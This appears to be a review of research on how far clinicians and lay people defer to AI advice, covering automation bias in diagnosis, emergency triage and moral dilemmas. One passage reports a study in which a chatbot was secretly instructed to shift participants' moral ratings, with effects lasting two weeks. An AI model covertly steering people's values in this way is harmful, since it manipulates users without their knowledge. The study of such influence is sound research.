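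Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of about 960 times per case when the recommendation was unsafe and about 700 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the explanations beside it, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference in attention to the explanations. The doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, and could see that the AI's dose was far from their own.

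*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) shows that resisting AI advice has a drawback. In the study, 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), first alone and then with an AI's rating beside their own. They knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not which five ratings were wrong.

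Dermatologists who were initially right switched to a wrong answer in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where the AI was wrong. Those who were initially wrong switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where the AI was right. The AI's help raised their overall accuracy from 64% to 65%, but they would have scored 79% if they had copied it every time. Under-reliance was by far the bigger problem, with 1,245 missed corrections against 82 wrong switches.

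The scoring may exaggerate this a little. Küper counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, so dermatologists counted as misled even if the AI only made them unsure, and didn't count as corrected if they moved from a confident mistake to "unsure". But Sánchez describes a similar result from a trial of a language model with 50 doctors and six complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or asked the model poor questions.

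### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how often the AI was wrong and in what the researchers counted.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Did clinicians give a first judgment? | What happened when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | No | Radiologists rated 54% to 80% of images wrongly |
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | No | Radiologists misdiagnosed about 50% of cases, other doctors about 62% |
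| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | No | Nurses and doctors accepted 50% of the advice |
| Küper | 21% | Yes | Dermatologists gave up 14% of their right first answers |
| Festor and colleagues | 33% | Yes | Doctors failed to stop 17% of the recommendations |

The low rates come from the two experiments that asked clinicians for a judgment before showing them the AI's advice, partly because those experiments can exclude errors made before the advice. In Küper's experiment, only 82 of the dermatologists' 625 final errors in cases with wrong advice were switches from a right answer. They had already been wrong in 49% of these cases before they saw the advice, because the images on which the AI erred happened to be harder for people too. The final answers alone would have suggested strong automation bias, since they were right in 70% of the cases where the AI was right and only 44% of those where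 it was wrong. The other experiments in the table can't separate switches from mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway, so their high figures must include some of those mistakes.

The other possible reason is psychological. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees the advice together with the X-ray may look for features that fit it, while one who has already given an answer may be reluctant to change it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Vienna doctors who estimated patients' chances of survival also gave a first judgment and still moved a third of the way towards the AI's estimate on average. None of these experiments directly compared showing the advice before and after a first judgment, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the order and how much from the arithmetic.

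The errors also differed in how easy they were to spot. The unsafe recommendations in the Imperial simulation were deliberately extreme, such as a large increase in a blood-pressure-raising drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could make doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. The simulation didn't test doctors on subtler errors, such as a dose only 20% too high, which would have been harder to catch.

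In the X-ray experiment, wrong advice did the most harm when the abnormality was somewhere doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Goddard describes an older study of computer-aided detection in which wrong prompts did no harm, mostly because the computer's false alarms didn't resemble human mistakes, so readers could easily dismiss them. In general, people defer more to advice that is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If so, clinicians may catch most absurd recommendations but miss many wrong ones that seem plausible, and plausible errors are probably more common than absurd ones in a system good enough for a hospital to buy.

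More experienced clinicians resisted wrong advice better in some studies, but not in all of them. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of the images wrong. Radiologists also resisted wrong advice on X-rays better than doctors from other specialties did. The more experienced dermatologists relied very slightly less on the AI, whether its advice was good or bad. At Imperial, senior and junior doctors stopped unsafe advice at similar rates, but the juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the seniors, and that may be a better safeguard than confidence.

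Goddard's review found that inexperienced clinicians can also gain the most from an aid that is right, so keeping decision aids away from juniors would protect them from some errors but deny help to those who need it most. Experience with a particular aid is different from experience in medicine. One study in the review found that people monitored a system less closely as they grew used to it.

Regular use of AI might also weaken the skill clinicians need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who examine the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. In procedures done without AI, they found such growths 28.4% of the time before their hospitals began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients or season could also explain the drop.

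An aid's track record has a similar effect. People catch the fewest errors when a system has generally been reliable and they are busy with other tasks, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Goddard's review includes evidence that people sometimes perform better with a less reliable aid, because its failures keep them alert. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may therefore have made the radiologists less alert. But early good advice can't be the full explanation, because the Imperial doctors also began with a safe recommendation, and the nurses and doctors in Choudhury's study began with four correct ones and then got feedback on every later error.

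The experimental rates are hard to apply to a real hospital. Sánchez notes that an AI in clinical use is wrong far less often than the 12 times in 40 that the radiologists faced. Rarer errors mean less harm overall, but a doctor who has seen the software be right 500 times in a row may be less likely to notice if the 501st recommendation is wrong, and an experiment with 40 cases can't measure that.

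### Alerts and ordinary care

Outside experiments, clinicians are notorious for overriding hospital software alerts. This looks like the opposite of automation bias, and it is a mistake only when the alert is right. Many alerts are wrong. Sánchez cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using to warn of sepsis. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who dismissed them all would usually have been right, but would have missed every true one. A high override rate can therefore mean that clinicians are sensibly ignoring a poor system, carelessly ignoring a good one, or some of both.

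The same model failed to flag two thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Doctors could make omission errors if they took the absence of an alarm as reassurance, even in a hospital where everybody had learned to ignore the alarms. The test measured the model's accuracy but not what doctors did, so it's unclear how often this happened.

Even careful clinicians would reject a lot of good advice if the software was rarely wrong. If 10 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did at Imperial, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations and 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97% of the recommendations they stopped would therefore be safe. They would probably intervene less as they came to know the system, but then they might also let more unsafe recommendations through.

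There is little direct evidence from patient care. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received drugs they didn't need. That acceptance rate is well below the rates in the mammography experiment, although the clinicians could check the computer's reading against the tracing.

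Sánchez also describes the most reassuring evidence, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. If readers had often overlooked cancers because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have come to light between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Readers with AI support also found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Individual readers may still have made mistakes by following the AI, but any such errors were too few to outweigh the cancers it helped them find. The trial tested one AI system in one national programme and did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

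## What happens to deference in emergencies and triage?

In an emergency, clinicians have little time to check a decision aid's advice. A triage nurse, who decides how urgently each arriving patient needs care, has three to five minutes to take in the patient's complaint, vital signs and medical history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. She can't read through old letters in that time, and she may be watching other patients too, so she might rely on the software more than a doctor in a quiet office would. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an Aviation Today article on Skitka's research, reports that people tend to make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer.

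Haste could also reduce deference, because advice takes time to read. A busy nurse may dismiss an alert without looking at it, especially if most earlier alerts were false.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that an error caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. A triage nurse who makes such an error might not be to blame, but her patient would still get the wrong priority, so how far she defers to the AI matters whether or not the error counts as automation bias.

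The best-known studies don't establish whether emergencies raise deference, because they didn't give people the same decision and the same advice with and without the pressure of an emergency.

### Simulated fires

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reported that, in a simulated engine fire, pilots with an automated checklist were three times as likely to shut down the wrong engine as those with a paper one. The study compared types of checklist, not levels of danger, so it can't show how much the emergency itself contributed to the difference. The researchers also had some crews carry out steps from memory, and concluded that this too discourages people from gathering information. A memorized drill may therefore carry some of the same risk as an automated aid.

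In another simulation, which Aviation Today describes, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to act on. The article suggests that self-doubt may explain some of this. A pilot who has lost track of events may assume that the computer has detected something he missed. The same could happen to a doctor who joins a resuscitation halfway through.

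In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, students had to divide their attention. They steered continuously with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds whether they had noticed or not. They followed most of the automated aid's wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Being busy may have mattered more than trust, but all the students were equally busy, so the experiment can't confirm this.

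The best-known study of obedience to a machine in an emergency is Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Each participant first dealt with a robot in a calm task. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and the participant had to choose whether to follow the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers found only one way to stop people following it, which was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

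The researchers offered less worrying explanations. Participants may have guessed they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. All of them chose whether to follow the robot with the alarm sounding, so the study can't show that the alarm made them more obedient.

### Intensive care triage in Vienna

In the Vienna experiment, doctors had to decide who should get intensive care, knowing that the pandemic had made beds scarce. Each doctor had four hours to go through the records of 59 real patients from ordinary wards. For each patient, the doctor saw the AI's estimate, gave a final survival rating, and then chose between intensive care and palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than to cure.

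Laxar and colleagues found that the Vienna doctors' reliance on the software's advice showed no significant trend over the session or the time of day. The researchers had wanted the doctors to feel overwhelmed, and expected them to rely on the software more as they tired. The doctors did speed up, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last. Their median weight on advice was 0.33, meaning they typically moved about a third of the way towards it. People in advice experiments generally move about 30% of the way, so the doctors deferred about as much as people usually do.

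The pressure may have been too mild to have an effect. Half the doctors finished with about an hour or more to spare, and practice alone could explain why they sped up. The experiment also had no comparison group without a time limit. The flat trend is decent evidence that a few hours of repetitive work don't raise deference, but a doctor at the end of a night shift might behave differently. Laxar and colleagues cite earlier research in which sleep-deprived people seemed to give advice more weight.

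In about half of the ratings, a graphic showed the factors supposedly behind the AI's estimate. The median weight doctors gave the estimate was 0.31 with this explanation and 0.35 without it, not a significant difference (p = 0.115). The doctors believed they were using two AI systems, but both gave the same estimates, and the researchers had filled the graphic with random values and some fictional factors. So the experiment shows only that a fake explanation didn't increase deference, and some doctors did question what it showed. The doctors later recalled trusting the system with explanations more, rating it a median of 7 out of 10 and the other 4, so the graphic seems to have increased their trust without changing how much weight they gave the AI's estimates.

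The doctors were fairly aware of the software's influence. Those who said it had affected them more had moved further (correlation 0.81). On average they rated its influence at 5.7 out of 10, well below the patient's age (8.9) and living situation (7.2). Both can affect survival, but a doctor who weighs them heavily may also be making a moral judgment about whom to save.

The doctors' final survival ratings were closely linked to who got a bed. In the researchers' statistical model, a patient rated at 30.4% had a 5% chance of admission, one rated at 50.6% had a 50% chance, and one rated at 70.8% had a 95% chance. The advice moved the doctors' ratings by a median of 4 percentage points, which would hardly matter for a patient at 15% or 90% but could decide admission for one near 50%. The doctors did not make an admission decision before they saw the advice, so the number of decisions the software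 changed has to be calculated from the ratings.

### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

Following an AI's advice can also make emergency decisions unfair. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

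Some participants received no advice, while the rest received advice from a language model. In some cases, the researchers had trained the model to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("you should call for police help") or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. The table shows the clinicians' odds of calling the police for each group of men relative to the comparison group, so a value of 1 means equal odds.

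| Advice | African-American compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Biased, as an instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Biased, as a flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the biased instructions produced a statistically significant disparity. The clinicians followed them about as readily as unbiased instructions. In both cases, an instruction to call the police nearly tripled their odds of doing so. Biased flags had no detectable effect on whether they called the police. But the unbiased model's flags also had less influence than its instructions (odds ratio 1.57 versus 2.74), so a hospital that switched to flags would lose some of the benefit of good advice.

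A flag may also leave more of the moral decision to the clinician than an instruction does. Sending the police can endanger a patient who isn't violent, and sending a medical team can endanger the team if he is. An instruction to call the police already includes a judgment about how much risk of violence justifies the call, while a flag only indicates that there is a risk.

The lack of bias among clinicians who received no advice is less certain. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating a man's race or religion outright might not trigger unconscious prejudice in the way that a name or an accent would. Although the experiment is about emergencies, it also provides little evidence about the effects of haste, because participants read the summaries online and the researchers excluded anyone who finished the survey in under five minutes.

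### Cardiac arrest alerts

Dispatchers who handled real emergencies in Copenhagen were much less influenced by an AI. Software listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it suspected a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and someone must start resuscitation at once. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned the flagged calls to two groups. Dispatchers saw a prominent on-screen alert for calls in one group and no alert for calls in the other.

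The main analysis covered 654 calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests. The dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the software had usually raised its alert about 20 seconds earlier.

If the dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have caught the 22 arrests they missed in the group with alerts. But 82% of the alerts were false, so those misses alone don't show that the dispatchers relied on the software too little. Across both groups, obeying every alert would have meant recognising 54 more arrests and sending a full emergency response to 1,519 more calls that weren't arrests, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Whether that is worth it is a value judgment, and the designers made a similar one when they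 set the confidence threshold for alerts.

The trial doesn't show why the alerts had so little effect. The dispatchers may have learned that most of them were false. The software also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could check an alert only by questioning the caller further. Workload may have played a part, but the trial did not compare busy shifts with quiet ones. The dispatchers also had little room to improve, since they recognised nine out of ten of these arrests without help. The trial was too small to rule out a gain of several percentage points.

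### AI triage in emergency departments

Some emergency departments now use AI for triage, but field studies reveal little about how far nurses defer to it. One of the largest, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), covers about 170,000 visits to three American emergency departments before and after they introduced a triage aid. The aid predicts whether a patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital, and turns these predictions into an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees this level within seconds, with an explanation, and can choose a different level.

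After the hospitals introduced the triage aid, nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%, and 39.7% in the middle level, down from 48.8%. The median stay in the department fell by 19 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those minutes to the aid. The nurses probably followed it to a considerable extent, because such a large shift is hard to explain otherwise. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the hospitals or their patients.

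These figures also don't separate good advice from bad. If the aid wrongly rated a patient as not urgent and the nurse agreed, that patient would count towards the gain in efficiency. An earlier study of an AI triage aid that shares an author with the 2026 study is more reassuring. It found that nurses with the aid were more attentive to patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*. Several of the 2026 study's authors work for the corporate group behind the aid, so an independent evaluation would be useful.

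Other field studies report only how often nurses or doctors agree with an AI. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites research from Canada and Australia where AI recommendations matched expert nurses' assessments in 76% to 92% of cases, but those nurses may well have reached the same conclusions alone. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's triage scores with those of doctors for 138 patients in Riyadh. The doctors gave their scores first, which is a sensible way to test the AI but means the AI could not influence them.

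Deference might do little harm for some predictions. A study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York compared an AI's predictions of who would need admission with those of more than 500 nurses, across nearly 50,000 visits. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that combining the two sets of predictions was not significantly more accurate than using the AI's alone. So a nurse who copied the AI's prediction would lose little accuracy on average. But this applies only to a factual prediction, not to the moral question of whom to treat first.

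Fear of blame may affect nurses' deference as much as lack of time does. When a Massachusetts health system introduced a triage aid, experienced nurses worried about its mistakes and their own liability, according to TechTarget. Managers assured them they would not get into trouble for overriding it. Without that assurance, a nurse might follow the aid simply to protect herself.

No published study appears to have measured deference to AI advice in a working emergency department. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments who had used the same AI triage system for at least three months, but measured their intention to use the system, not how often they followed its advice. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, a review, reports a lack of empirical trials.

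### A direct test of time pressure

The most direct medical evidence on time pressure comes from pathology, which is not an emergency specialty. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues use as evidence of strong automation bias. In the experiment, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the rest.

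A switch counted as wrong if the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain genetic test, and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. Reliance was scored from 0 to 1, like weight on advice.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
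| Average reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Wrong switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error after a wrong switch, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Reliance on the AI rose significantly under time pressure (p = 0.017), but only by 0.06. Rosbach and colleagues found a difference of about the same size between experts with 5 to 10 years of experience and those with 10 to 15, who relied on the AI less. The number of wrong switches did not change.

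Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the experts' errors after a wrong switch were larger. The evidence is weak because each average comes from only 19 cases, the errors varied a lot from case to case, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. They also acknowledge that there may have been too few wrong switches to detect a change in their frequency.

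Even the rise in reliance might not reflect greater deference. Suppose an expert says 40% in the first round, the AI says 60%, and she says 50% in the second round. The formula divides the distance she moved (10 points) by the sum of that distance and her remaining distance from the AI (another 10), which gives 0.5. But she might have changed her answer to 50% without the AI's advice, and the formula would still count the change as reliance. People in a hurry are probably less consistent, so the countdown could have raised the score without increasing the AI's influence.

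If the experts did rely on the AI more, that may have been sensible, because advice deserves more weight when your own judgment is less reliable. Their own estimates got worse under the countdown, while the AI was not under time pressure. The countdown reduced their accuracy less when they had the AI's help than when they worked alone, although that difference was not statistically significant.

Rosbach and colleagues cite two studies from outside medicine, one that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and one that found less, and suggest that the effect depends on the task. They also point out that time pressure in practice usually comes from a heavy caseload, not from a countdown.

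One experiment suggests that time pressure makes clinicians rely slightly more on an AI, but the task was far from an emergency. The more worrying claim, that doctors and nurses accept wrong advice more often in a crisis than when they have time to think, is still an assumption. There are good reasons to expect it, and it may well be true, but the Copenhagen dispatchers took very little notice of an AI in real emergencies.

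## Do people defer to an AI on moral questions as they do on factual ones?

Many people change their answers to moral questions when an AI advises them. In most experiments, they follow its advice about as often as the same advice from a person, although most say they would rather have a human advisor. But almost all of the evidence comes from lay people judging invented dilemmas. The few studies with medical staff asked whom they would trust with a decision, not whether they would follow bad advice.

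### Advice on the footbridge

The largest effect comes from the footbridge dilemma, a standard problem in moral philosophy. A runaway tram is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge onto the tracks, which will kill him. Most people think pushing him would be wrong.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people advice on this dilemma and then asked them what was right. ChatGPT had written the advice in December 2022, when it sometimes argued for pushing the stranger and sometimes against. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". For some participants, they removed the argument and left only the recommendation.

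| Advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The smallest gap is 43 percentage points, for advice from ChatGPT with an argument, so at least 43% of people in that group would have answered differently if they had received the opposite advice. Neither the source of the advice nor the inclusion of an argument made a significant difference.

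On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority at 2.28 and the moral advisor's at 2.91. They found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument (3.95) than without one (3.29), but the argument didn't make them follow it more often. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people facing a painful choice accept any advice as a way out and find reasons for it afterwards. This may be right, but the experiment didn't measure whether the advice relieved anyone. Some participants may have had no firm view and treated the advice as a hint.

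Every group in the experiment received advice, so it can't show how much each recommendation changed people's answers. The researchers also left out anyone who couldn't recall the advice and its source. Those people were probably the least influenced, so the effect on everyone who read the advice may be smaller than reported.

The experiment with ChatGPT and the footbridge dilemma does not measure automation bias, because the dilemma contains no contrary evidence for participants to check. Someone who follows ChatGPT's advice has only taken a side on a question that philosophers also disagree about.

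### Do reasons make the advice more persuasive?

Another experiment suggests that an AI's reasons do matter. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted a classic test of conformity in which actors give the same odd answer one after another and the real participant then answers aloud. They divided 165 people in Russia into four groups. One group heard actors on a video call, one heard an AI give answers without reasons, one heard the AI add a sentence or two of moral reasoning, and a control group heard nobody. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave an answer that most people would reject.

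Venerina and colleagues report that people conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the AI that did not (a standardised difference of 0.80, usually considered large). Conformity to the AI that gave reasons did not differ significantly from conformity to the actors, but with about 41 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The main result is hard to interpret because of how the researchers scored conformity. They measured how far each participant's answers were from reference answers, and counted a small distance as conformity. But they say the reference answers came from the control group, which heard no advice. If so, a small distance would mean that the participant had resisted the AI. The interviews fit the researchers' reading better than this one. Several people who heard only the AI's answers dismissed it as badly trained or soulless, while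 some who heard its reasons thought it knew more about morality than they did.

Participants also wrote their answers down privately. Among those who heard the actors, the written answer differed from the spoken one 56% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that gave none. People seem to have agreed with the actors partly to avoid standing out, and to have felt little need to do that with the AI.

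If reasons did help in Russia, one possible explanation for why they didn't help in the footbridge dilemma is that ChatGPT's recommendation alone already had such a large effect that an argument could add little. Another is that the footbridge advice was easier to accept without reasons, because thoughtful people disagree about that dilemma and a recommendation either way sounds sensible. The Russian participants heard an AI give an unpopular answer 12 times, and without reasons they may have concluded that it was broken.

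The second explanation would be bad news for hospitals, because it implies that giving reasons increases acceptance most when the advice looks wrong. A doctor might dismiss a bare recommendation to override a patient's wishes but accept the same recommendation if it came with two sentences about preventing harm. Neither experiment tested this directly.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People seem to follow moral advice much less when they have already committed to an answer. *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral thesis (Wolff, 2026), reports an experiment with 358 people recruited through a German university. Each decided four moral dilemmas, including the footbridge dilemma. After each decision, they read two sentences of advice, supposedly from ChatGPT or an earlier participant, and said how likely they were to decide the same way again.

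People changed sides in 36 of 275 cases (13%) when ChatGPT's advice opposed their first decision, and in 49 of 294 (17%) when the same advice seemed to come from a person. The difference was not significant. Wolff also reports that people who kept their decision still moved towards the advice on the answer scale, but they had not used that scale before the advice, so we can't tell how far they moved.

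In the footbridge dilemma, only 5 of the 103 people who had refused to push the stranger changed their minds when advised to push him. Of the 31 who had been willing to push him, 10 changed their minds when advised not to. If nobody changed sides after advice they already agreed with, about 27% would approve of pushing after advice to push, and 16% after advice not to. This 11-point gap is far smaller than the 43 to 59 points that Krügel and colleagues found.

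The studies of wrong medical advice left unclear whether asking people for a first judgment protects them or only removes their own mistakes from the count. The second explanation doesn't work here because both figures compare people who received opposite advice on the same dilemma. But the experiments also differed in country, wording and the kind of answer people gave, so asking for a judgment first may not explain the whole difference.

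Wolff's 13% is close to the equivalent figure for a factual question. The dermatologists who rated skin lesions before seeing an AI's rating switched to the AI's side in about 11% of the cases where either the dermatologist or the AI was right, but not both. Doctors judging lesions and mostly young Germans judging dilemmas are very different groups, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the two figures provide no evidence that people defer much less on moral questions.

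A yes-or-no question can miss small changes in a person's moral judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American military cadets a dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians (1) to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers (5). Over the previous three months, 41 of the cadets had worked with a humanoid robot assistant and the other 21 with a human one. After each cadet had chosen, the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant option 5.

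The cadets' median answer moved from 2 to 3, a third of the way to the advised answer. The Vienna doctors typically moved just as far towards an AI's survival estimates. But only about half of the cadets changed their answer at all, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human.

The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 returned to their original answers. The first recommendation seems to have drawn their attention to one side of the dilemma without giving them a new conviction. But no group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked repeatedly.

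### Can the effect last?

A conversation designed to persuade may have a more lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

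| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, so the evidence supports only the claim that the shifts lasted.

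Even that is a little uncertain, because the first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. People who give an unusually low or high rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody has argued with them. The neutral condition mixed high and low first ratings, so this drift would mostly cancel out there. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as an explanation. The neutral chats also never mentioned the act, so any discussion of it, even with a friend, might have had some of the same effect.

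Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people didn't notice the manipulation. This is weak evidence, because nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

A hospital would not normally set up a decision aid to push doctors away from their first opinion. But a doctor who argues with an AI about one patient might still apply a slightly different standard to the next, and a record of the first decision wouldn't show that change.

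### Kidneys and rescue drones

AI seems to have less influence on decisions about allocating scarce treatment, which are closer to medicine than the choice of whether to push a stranger off a bridge. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies in which lay people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. One patient would live longer after the transplant, and the other had more children to support. Some participants first received a random "AI assessment" of what they cared about most.

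In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, received the assessment, and then made the same choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect (p = 0.30 for people told they cared about life expectancy, p = 0.54 for those told they cared about dependants).

In the second study, of 322 people, those who received an assessment saw it before making any choices. People told that they cared more about life expectancy gave the kidney to the patient expected to live longer in 56% of choices, compared with 45% for people who received no assessment (p = 0.056). The p-value was 0.057 in a second group, whom the researchers also asked whether they agreed with the assessment. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the expected direction, and the usual two-sided test would roughly double them. Telling people that they cared more about dependants again had no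 detectable effect.

The third study, with 369 people, compared the AI with "expert psychologists". Participants favoured the longer-lived patient in 40% of choices without an assessment, 45% after one from the AI (p = 0.15) and 60% after one from the psychologists (p < 0.001). So the strongest result in the three studies is that the supposed human experts influenced people's choices, and the evidence that the AI did so is weak.

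This contrasts with the footbridge experiment, where the source made no difference. Chan and colleagues suggest that the word "expert" may have given the psychologists more credibility. The assessment was also a claim about the participants' own values rather than advice on what to do, and people may expect a psychologist to understand their values better than an AI does. The null result in the first study may also have been due to the order of the tasks, since those participants had made ten choices of their own before the AI assessed them. The researchers suggest that the participants may already have settled on a rule.

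In another experiment, people trusted an AI less than they trusted a human on moral matters but followed it at least as often. In *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), 428 lay people controlled a simulated drone. Some had to deliver gas masks after a chemical accident, and others to shoot down a terrorist's drone where it would kill the fewest people. In one rescue, they could send their drone to a place with an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, or a 48% chance of saving 92. They had 30 seconds to decide. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI.

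Participants rated the AI lower than the human expert on moral trust (4.46 against 5.00) but higher on capability (5.66 against 5.15). They could also mark a quality as not applicable, and for moral qualities such as integrity they did so nearly three times as often for the AI as for the expert. Some participants may therefore have thought that an AI can't have moral qualities, rather than that this one was immoral.

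| Decision | Followed the AI | Followed the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | 50% |
| Second | 45% | 51% |
| Third | 61% | 54% |
| Fourth | 62% | 57% |

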